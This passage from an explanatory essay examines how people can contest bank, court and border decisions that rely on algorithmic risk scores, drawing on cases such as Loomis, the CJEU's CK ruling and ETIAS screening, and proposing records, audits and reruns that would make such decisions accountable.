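The court found no violation but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry five warnings: the maker keeps its method secret; the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals; some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk; nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population; and it was meant for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

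The court's first two answers resemble the bank's two replies. The court said the scores were accurate enough to use but had too little influence for Loomis to need the weights. It avoided contradicting itself by pointing to the judge's independent reasons. But the main evidence that those reasons would have been enough was the judge's statement, made after sentencing, that the scores had changed nothing. He may have been right, though a judge can't easily tell whether he anchored on a score, and Loomis had no way to test the judge's statement.

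Checking the inputs was also of limited use, because Loomis could have found a wrong date in his criminal record but not a weight that exaggerated the importance of his school grades. The warnings don't solve this, because a judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority defendants still doesn't know whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

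### A refused phone contract in Austria

The CJEU has given people scored by credit agencies a stronger right to learn how the score came about. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. The data protection authority ordered the company to tell her, and an Austrian court held that the company had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information or to explain properly why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that judgment, the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, so she still had no explanation. She sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU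 what the company had to disclose.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

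The joiner could learn from such an explanation that the unpaid bill raised her risk from 7.5 to 14 per cent, and that without it she would have been below the cut-off of 10. She could then explain about her wrist, or show that the bill belonged to somebody else. She wouldn't need to see the bureau's other weights.

The CJEU also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore couldn't keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. A judge in Vienna may still decide that CK can't see part of the method, but somebody independent of the company will have looked at it, whereas in *Loomis* neither the defendant nor the judges saw the weights.

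However, this right to an explanation comes from the part of the GDPR on automated decisions. After the SCHUFA judgment, the joiner can use this right against the bureau if the bank relied heavily on the score. If the bank says the score was only advice, the bureau can say that it made no decision and doesn't owe her this kind of explanation. She would then have to prove how much the score mattered before she could find out how it worked. She could still request a copy of her personal data, which might reveal a bill that isn't hers.

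### The explanation owed by the bank

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this problem by giving people a right to a clear explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The right applies when the organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the duty to explain applies even if the bank's clerk made the decision. The bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

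In theory, this would give the joiner the third item on her list, but the bank would have to find out what the clerk was thinking, which its form did not record. It might question him months later about one of the 32 applicants he saw that day. It could also write a general account of how its clerks use scores, but the joiner would learn very little from that about her own refusal.

The right doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. EU or national law can also restrict it, which matters most in policing and border control. And it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a bank might try to send the joiner back to the bureau under the GDPR. That would be a poor answer, because the bureau can't tell her how the clerk interpreted the score.

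It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems, while Article 86 is in a different part. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that it has no effect until the definition does. The exemption for older systems could delay the right further.

### Airline passengers and models that nobody can explain

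People crossing a border find it harder than borrowers to challenge a decision, because the authorities have security reasons for keeping their methods secret. Under EU law, national units compare airlines' passenger data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged this scheme, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU allowed it to continue within strict limits.

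The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software picked out turned out to be false matches when staff checked them. Staff must therefore review each match individually, without automated means, before passing it on. They need objective criteria for this review, and if their result differs from the software's, the authorities must prefer the staff's result.

The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human involvement, partly because such a system may be too opaque for anyone to know why it picked out a passenger. A reviewer who can't find out why there was a match can't properly review it, and the passenger may be unable to get an effective remedy in court. The loan clerk has the same difficulty with the red field, but his bank expects him to cope with it.

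According to Karaiskou and Vavoula's *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the judgment doesn't require the authorities to reveal the criteria to a passenger who objects during the administrative procedure. But the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that he can decide whether to go to court. If he does, he and the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, except where state security is at risk.

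Karaiskou and Vavoula interpret the judgment to mean that authorities must also tell people about the automated processing and explain its result in their case. Courts have not yet tested this interpretation on the EU's newer border systems.

### A travel authorisation refused by email

One of those systems is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Visitors who don't need a visa will have to apply online before they travel, and officials will see only the applications that produce a "hit".

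ETIAS is not in operation yet, so any problems with its remedies are predictions based on its rules. It was originally due in November 2023. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) attributes the latest delay partly to technical difficulties and long queues at the new Entry/Exit System, which records when visitors enter and leave. According to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, the official website still gave no start date in November 2026, although the Polish government reportedly expects a launch between April and June 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU plans new digital travel app to cut border queues, boost security* still described ETIAS as a planned system in December.

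ETIAS will register a hit if it finds the applicant's data in police or migration databases, or if the applicant matches its screening rules. As Karaiskou and Vavoula explain, the rules combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, city of residence, education and occupation group. The European Commission defines the risks using statistics on groups of travellers who overstay or are refused unusually often. A Central Unit at the EU's border agency turns these risks into screening rules and checks each hit. If the hit is correct, a National Unit in one of the member states decides on the application.

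A hypothetical applicant, a 23-year-old waiter, wants to visit his sister in Lyon. He matches a rule that flags young men in his city who work in restaurants. The rule exists because 5 per cent of them have overstayed, compared with 1 per cent of all visitors. Out of 1,000 men like him, 950 would go home on time. The Central Unit confirms the hit because he is 23 and a waiter. An official in the French National Unit then has to decide whether he is one of the 50 who would overstay.

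The official must assess him individually and cannot refuse him automatically because of the hit. She can ask for more documents and, in exceptional cases, interview him. But Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that the rules don't require her to include facts about him in her assessment. They worry that officials will make superficial assessments and keep refusing people without considering their circumstances.

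If the official refuses the application, the waiter will get an email with a standard form. One of the grounds listed on it is that the applicant poses an "illegal immigration risk". The official must also fill in a box with the facts and her reasons. Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome this box, which isn't compulsory on the corresponding form for visa refusals, but they doubt it will give people enough information to challenge the assumptions behind a screening rule. The authorities will keep the rules secret so that travellers can't get around them, and the public information about ETIAS needn't mention profiling, so the waiter may never learn that a rule flagged him.

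Karaiskou and Vavoula say this could make the screening rules impossible to contest. Much will depend on what officials write in the box. If they write "Young waiters from your city often overstay", the waiter could respond by sending his employment contract and the lease on his flat. "You pose an illegal immigration risk" would give him nothing to answer. In an earlier case about two visa refusals, the CJEU held that authorities must give the essence of their reasons as well as the ground for refusal, so a French court might well reject the second version.

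He has several possible remedies, but each covers only part of the problem:

| Remedy | Where he would use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against the refusal | France, under French law | He is abroad, may not speak French and may not know about the rule |
| Request to correct or erase his data | The Central Unit or the National Unit, which must reply within 30 days | His data is correct |
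| Complaint about data processing | The French data protection authority, or the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU agency | He has to know which body did what |
| Complaint under the AI Act | The supervising authority | The Act doesn't cover AI in these border systems until the end of 2030, and the screening rules may not use AI at all |

The right to correct data is most useful for the first kind of hit. If a police database matches the waiter to a wanted man of the same name, he can prove the mistake, and the authorities must fix the record. Courts have overturned decisions that relied on wrong entries in Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers. But a screening rule can wrongly flag the waiter even when every fact about him is accurate, and then he has no data to correct.

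The division of work between the EU and the member states also makes a decision harder to challenge. Applicants can send a request about their data to either unit. Karaiskou and Vavoula see a single EU contact point as an advantage for people unfamiliar with foreign authorities, but they fear the Central Unit will simply forward requests to the National Units. On appeal, the French official can defend her own assessment, but the Central Unit wrote the rule that brought the waiter to her attention, and a French court doesn't supervise an EU agency.

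Few people are likely to get that far. The authorisation costs €20, and a French lawyer would cost many times more. In the first four years or so of the EU's visa database, applicants made only a few dozen requests to see their data. Most applicants may have had no complaint, but other evidence suggests they didn't know they could ask. Only 11 per cent of about 570 visa applicants interviewed for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency said they had learned from the application form how the authorities would process their data.

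Unchallenged refusals can also affect later applicants. Suppose officials refuse 300 of the 1,000 men who match the rule, mostly because they match it. The group then has a refusal rate of 30 per cent, and refusal rates are among the statistics that the Commission uses to define risks. At the next review, due within six months, these refusals could look like new evidence against young waiters.

### Explaining a decision and contesting it

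Contesting a decision means claiming that it was incorrect or unlawful, which is different from asking why an organisation made it. The joiner might get a perfect explanation and still find that nobody has the power to change the result. She might also win without an explanation, for example by proving that the unpaid bill belongs to another customer.

An explanation can make a bad decision look better than it is. If the bureau tells the joiner that the unpaid bill raised her risk to 14 per cent, she knows why the field was red, and the answer sounds reasonable. But she still doesn't know whether the bill should have counted that much for someone with a broken wrist. The CJEU suggested showing people how different data would have changed the result. This has the same weakness, because, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed, such explanations can't prove that a particular applicant's result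 is wrong.

What the joiner needs in order to contest the refusal depends on her complaint:

| The joiner's complaint | What would support it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bill was for €30, not €3,000 | The bill | The joiner |
| An unpaid bill means less if the person was injured | Repayment records of people who missed bills because of an injury | Possibly nobody, since the bureau doesn't record injuries |
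| The clerk ignored her steady orders | A record of what he considered | Nobody, because the form doesn't ask |
| The cut-off of 10 per cent is too strict | What the bank loses on a bad loan and earns on a good one | The bank |

An explanation of the score helps with the first complaint and perhaps the second. The other two are about what the bank and its clerk did with the score. Karaiskou and Vavoula make a similar point about officials: explaining how an algorithm reached its result may not legally justify the decision, so they think the authorities should also disclose the legal and factual reasoning of the official who reviewed the result.

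### Are clerks without scores any easier to challenge?

The joiner would not necessarily be better off if the bank got rid of the score. A clerk who distrusts self-employed people could still refuse her and give "insufficient security" as the reason. She couldn't check how much he had counted her self-employment against her either, and he might sincerely deny that he had done so.

People are often poor judges of what influences them. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 college freshmen. One was a formula that used only a student's high school rank and aptitude test score. The other was the judgment of counsellors, who had both figures as well as interviews and further tests. The formula did slightly better. The two figures explained 49 per cent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions but only 31 per cent of the variation in the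 students' grades, so the counsellors had relied on them too heavily, despite having other information. Sarbin could discover this only because he had the counsellors' written predictions and the students' grades.

A recorded score makes such checks much easier. An investigator could take 1,000 old applications, change "self-employed" to "salaried", rerun the bureau's model and count how many leave the red band. Nobody can do this with a clerk, who will remember some of the applicants and may behave better when he knows he is being tested. Researchers could study the fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool because they could recalculate its scores.

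Written criteria are also easier for opponents to challenge. The UK Home Office withdrew its visa tool after campaigners brought a legal challenge over its use of nationality. Karaiskou and Vavoula mention a similar tool that helped officials in New Zealand choose whom to deport. The government stopped using it after evidence emerged that it targeted Indian students. If individual officials had simply been more suspicious of some nationalities, their bias would have been much harder to prove.

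This is a good argument for keeping records of scores, but it does little to help someone challenging a single decision alone. Campaigners can spend years on a case and researchers can get access to thousands of files, but the joiner has only one refusal and no right to run the bureau's model. Even an investigator with full access would test only the score. If the bank stores the score but not the clerk's opinion, the investigator can find a misread phone bill but can't tell whether the clerk would have lent to the joiner without the red field.

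## What could make these decisions accountable

A bank could record its clerks' opinions by adding a box to a form. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks repairs like this don't go far enough. Green, who also ran the trials with Chen, collected 41 policy documents that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. His argument against them runs like this:

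1. These policies let a government use a flawed algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions.
2. People can't reliably do the overseeing that the policies ask of them.
3. So the oversight gives little protection, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When the algorithm does harm, the overseer takes the blame instead of those who chose it.
5. So the policies protect agencies and suppliers more than affected people.

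The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Policies that require meaningful oversight usually call for an overseer who can override the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green answers that most overrides make decisions worse, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong results, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

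Green mentions the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where workers caught many of the tool's errors, so it is too strong to say that people can't oversee scores. The argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody knows whether a particular group of staff can oversee a particular score until somebody tests them. Green found no policy that required such a test before an agency started using an algorithm.

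*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the third premise. In the study, 223 people read about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals, either with software alone or with software and a human. They rated the mixed arrangement as more able and more benevolent. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity higher also tended to find the process fairer. They were judging a description, so they couldn't know whether the human would catch any errors. Earlier comparisons of mixed and fully automated decisions were inconclusive, and two found no significant difference. Still, a bank may be able to make its refusals look fairer by having a clerk review them, even if the clerk never changes a decision.

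For the fourth premise, Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the investigators were partly to blame, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use such software.

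### Justifying the score before using it

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision before using it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could handle most of a routine decision. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have people decide alone. He would also have them decide alone in mixed cases, unless rigorous tests show that the algorithm helps them.

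These tests would examine how people use the algorithm, first with laypeople, because such experiments are quick, and then with practitioners. The agency would have to publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For a bank, the financial supervisor could review the report.

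The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has asked for something similar, though for tools already in use. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urged the tax authority to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools. An explanatory note, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, sets conditions for automated risk selection without a specific legal basis. They include examining and countering the risk of discrimination, then checking periodically whether discrimination still occurs.

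The obvious objections to Green's proposal are cost and delay. Suppose a bank decides 10,000 loan applications a year and its clerks get 70 per cent of them right without the score. Delaying the score by a year would mean 400 fewer correct decisions if the score would have raised that rate to 74 per cent, but 400 more if it would have lowered it to 66 per cent. To detect a difference of four points reliably, the bank would need about 2,000 test decisions with the score and 2,000 without it. At fifteen minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one clerk. A large bank can easily afford this, but a small town's welfare office might not be able to.

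A more serious objection is that Green's default keeps unaided human decisions in place, which have never had to pass a test either. Green replies, correctly, that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways, but the agency might not do so. A limited trial in which some clerks see the score and others don't would be a reasonable compromise, and it would produce the evidence that nobody had in the Austrian case.

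### An opinion before the score

In such a trial, or in ordinary use, the bank could have the clerk talk to the joiner, read her account history and enter his own decision before the red field appears. He could still change his decision afterwards, but the bank would keep both entries. The clerk would have to form his own opinion, and anyone reviewing the file later could see whether the decision changed after he saw the score.

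Participants in Green and Chen's trials did best under this arrangement. A study by Gaube and colleagues, which Barot describes, may help to explain why. Doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human, although humans had written all of it. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it carried. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they hadn't yet reached a view, not because they deferred to computers.

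Having a view first can also make people stubborn. Barot reports that advice influenced people less when it contradicted their earlier opinion, though that is when it could improve their accuracy most.

A busy clerk could turn the first entry into a formality by typing "lend" for everyone, but the bank would soon notice. It would be harder to spot a clerk who guesses the score because his manager likes entries that match it. To remove that temptation, the bank would have to keep first entries out of staff appraisals.

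### Reasons for following the score

The bank asks for a written reason only when a clerk lends to someone in the red band. If it asked for one for every decision, overriding the score would no longer take more work than following it, and the file would also explain the refusals. If writing a reason took two minutes and the clerk still spent fifteen minutes with each applicant, he would see 28 people a day instead of 32. If the bank still expected 32, he would have to spend less time with each applicant. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) warns that time pressure can affect how people decide.

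The evidence for this measure is indirect. People tend to check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision, but Green lists written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Barot points out that blame can also push people to defer to the algorithm. If everyone holds the algorithm responsible for the decisions it suggests, a clerk takes a personal risk only when he departs from it. Asking for reasons whether he follows the algorithm or overrides it should make the risks more equal, though a manager can easily undo this.

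In Poland, for example, some managers of employment offices discouraged or prohibited overrides of a job-seeker profiling system because they feared scrutiny from above. The example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

Written reasons can also turn into stock phrases. If the bank records "insufficient security" for 400 refusals in a month, it has hardly explained any of them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final Dutch guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A clerk who wrote only "14 per cent, above cut-off" would not show that he had done this. He would at least have to say how he assessed the joiner's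 wrist and her orders.

### Checking the agreements too

Somebody also has to read the reasons. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. The sample should also include enough agreements and overrides. If clerks follow the score in 950 of 1,000 cases, a random 10 per cent will contain only about five overrides. It would be better to check all 50 overrides and 100 of the agreements.

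Suppose the reviewers find that the clerk missed an important fact in 10 of the 50 overrides and 20 of the 100 agreements. The rate is 20 per cent in both groups, but that would mean about 190 such mistakes among all the agreements and only 10 among the overrides. A bank that checked only its overrides would miss 95 per cent of these mistakes.

Reviewers can find an overlooked contract, but to judge the clerks' refusals they would also need the bank to make test loans to randomly chosen high-risk applicants. If a sound loan earns €200 and one with a missed payment loses €1,800, a hundred loans to people with the joiner's 14 per cent risk of missing a payment would cost the bank about €8,000. Around 14 borrowers should miss a payment, but the number could easily be anywhere from 7 to 21 by chance. The bank would therefore need several hundred test loans to learn much, and some borrowers would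 get into debt they couldn't manage. Testing a court's decisions is even harder, because a court can hardly release defendants at random.

The audit can become a formality if the reviewers see the score and the clerk's decision before they form a view, because they might then just agree with both.

### Testing the clerk and the score together

A developer normally tests how well its model predicts outcomes. These tests can be a very poor guide to the decisions people will make with the model, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to lend to or hire from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to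 pay back, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well they chose.

Some professionals had no computed advice. Others had advice from either a "generic" model that used gender and nationality or a "fair" one that didn't, and the researchers told them which model they had. The models were right about 85 to 92 per cent of the time in the researchers' own tests, which may overstate how accurate they would be for new people. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. But even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Participants with advice earned no more than those without it.

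Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The generic model shifted their choices against women and Italians. The fair model removed a bias against men but not the bias over nationality. A bank that had tested only the models would have been largely wrong to expect better loans from both and less discrimination from the fair one. The experiment used small sums and artificial tasks, so it can't predict what would happen at a particular bank, but it is a good reason for the bank to run its own test.

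The bank could also test its clerks with planted errors, such as an invented application in which a €30 bill appears as €3,000. The EDPS recommends such exercises. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), a draft of the Dutch guidance also suggested "mystery shopping" with false data. These tests show whether clerks catch obvious mistakes, but not whether they can tell which of two plausible views is right. They also lose their value once clerks learn to recognise the invented applicants, or if the bank runs them only once, before launch. The EDPS recommends reconsidering the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, so the bank would have to repeat its tests when the bureau updated its model.

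### One body that answers

The joiner currently has to complain about the phone bill to one body and about the clerk to another. Instead, the bank could name a department that answers for the whole refusal, including the bureau's score. She would write one letter, and the bank would have to get the bureau's explanation and defend the refusal. If the bureau had made the mistake, the bank could recover its costs from the bureau. EU data protection law already uses a similar idea for compensation when two organisations are responsible for the same harm.

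The case for this measure rests on fairness and convenience more than on measured results. The bank chose the bureau and set the clerk's working conditions, so it can find out what went wrong more easily than the joiner can. According to PPC Land, the Dutch draft said organisations must not shift responsibility onto the person who assesses the output. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations look for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat.

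This would be a formality if the department could only forward letters. The bank's contract with the bureau would have to give the bank access to the joiner's inputs and the reasons for her score, and someone in the department would need authority to change the decision. The joiner should also keep her rights against the bureau, or the bureau would have less reason to be careful.

### Evidence the joiner can test

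An answer from the bank is more useful to the joiner if she can check it. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that the Dutch authority sees the purpose of an explanation as letting people check whether their data is accurate and the processing lawful, and challenge the decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) doubts that an explanation is enough for this. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still can't verify it or produce evidence against it.

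Stewart proposes a right to run the system again with different inputs. The joiner could remove the unpaid phone bill and see how the score changes. She wouldn't need to see the model's weights or sue anyone first.

Banks and bureaus would have some reason to worry about their trade secrets. If a model adds up 20 weighted facts and turns the total into a probability, 21 well-chosen queries are enough to work out every weight. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives run the tests in some high-risk areas. A bureau could also return just "red" or "green", but then the joiner would learn much less.

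Stewart studied 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to see how much access to evidence matters. Among the cases with a result, people who had at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this doesn't show that access causes success, because stronger cases may be more likely both to get evidence and to win.

The way Stewart sorted the cases adds to this problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, and as none if their claims stayed general. A specific claim is also more likely to win, whatever evidence supports it. One researcher did all the sorting, and 17 of the 28 cases without access are still undecided.

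Evidence also doesn't help people whose claim the law rejects. In six of the cases, people had full access to evidence about an online platform's algorithm and still lost, because US law shields platforms from liability. The joiner has a similar problem if the bank owes her nothing beyond lawful treatment. A rerun also can't show her what the clerk thought of the bill, so she needs his first opinion and his reasons. A bank could comply by sending her 300 pages of codes unless the rule requires a form she can read.

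### If the records are missing

All of this gives the bank a reason to keep poor records, since the joiner can't use a document that doesn't exist. A court or ombudsman could remove that incentive by shifting the burden of proof, so that a bank that couldn't produce the clerk's first opinion would have to prove that the score hadn't decided the matter. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach when Uber couldn't show what its reviewers were qualified to judge.

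The EDPS suggests a related presumption for organisations themselves. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and oversee it effectively. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

If the bank has no record of the clerk's opinion, a court can fairly presume that the score decided the loan, because recording the opinion would have taken only a few seconds. Presuming that the refusal was wrong would go too far, since the bank could then lose a case over a good decision because of a computer fault. The bank should also be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as notes of the conversation.

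A bank that fears the presumption might write the missing reasons after a complaint arrives. Automatic timestamps would make this harder, but a clerk could still write something bland and safe when making the decision. Somebody therefore has to compare the reasons with the rest of the file.

### The joiner's loan with better records

Suppose the joiner asks for her €8,000 at a bank that has adopted all of these measures. The clerk first wants to lend to her, then sees the score and refuses. Her file now contains this:

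| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| First opinion, 10:12 | Lend. Low income in two months because of a broken wrist; steady orders since |
| Score, shown at 10:13 | 14 per cent; cut-off 10 per cent; main factor: unpaid phone bill, March |
| Final decision, 10:17 | Refuse |
| Reason | "The bill worries me, and the score is right more often than I am" |
| Bank's joint tests, self-employed applicants | Score right about 60 per cent of the time, clerks without it 70 per cent |
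| Who answers | Head of consumer lending, for the bank and the bureau |

The bank can no longer say that the score was only advice, because at 10:12 the clerk would have lent to her. This would also help her if she had to prove that the bank refused her the loan because of a mistake in the score, or that the bureau's score had counted as the decision. The clerk's disagreement is now visible despite his signature, and an ombudsman can see that he listened to her.

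The joiner can also use the bank's own tests, which show that clerks judge self-employed applicants more accurately than the score does. The clerk deferred to the score because it is usually more accurate. If the bank never told him about this exception, the fault lies mainly with the bank. The joiner also reruns the score without the unpaid phone bill, gets 7.5 per cent, and sends a hospital letter to show why she didn't pay it.

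The head of consumer lending has to reply to all of this. He could cite figures for tradespeople with sound accounts, if those support the score. He also has to explain why the bill should count against someone who couldn't work. He can't tell her to ask the bureau, which may not know. An ombudsman could reasonably tell the bank to decide again with the hospital letter in the file.

Suppose the bank made test loans to 40 randomly chosen self-employed people with scores of about 14 per cent, and only three missed a payment. That is 7.5 per cent, well below the cut-off. But if the true risk were 14 per cent, three or fewer would still miss a payment about one time in six. The result supports the joiner's case, but it doesn't prove that the score overstates the risk for people like her, and it can't show whether she herself would have paid on time.
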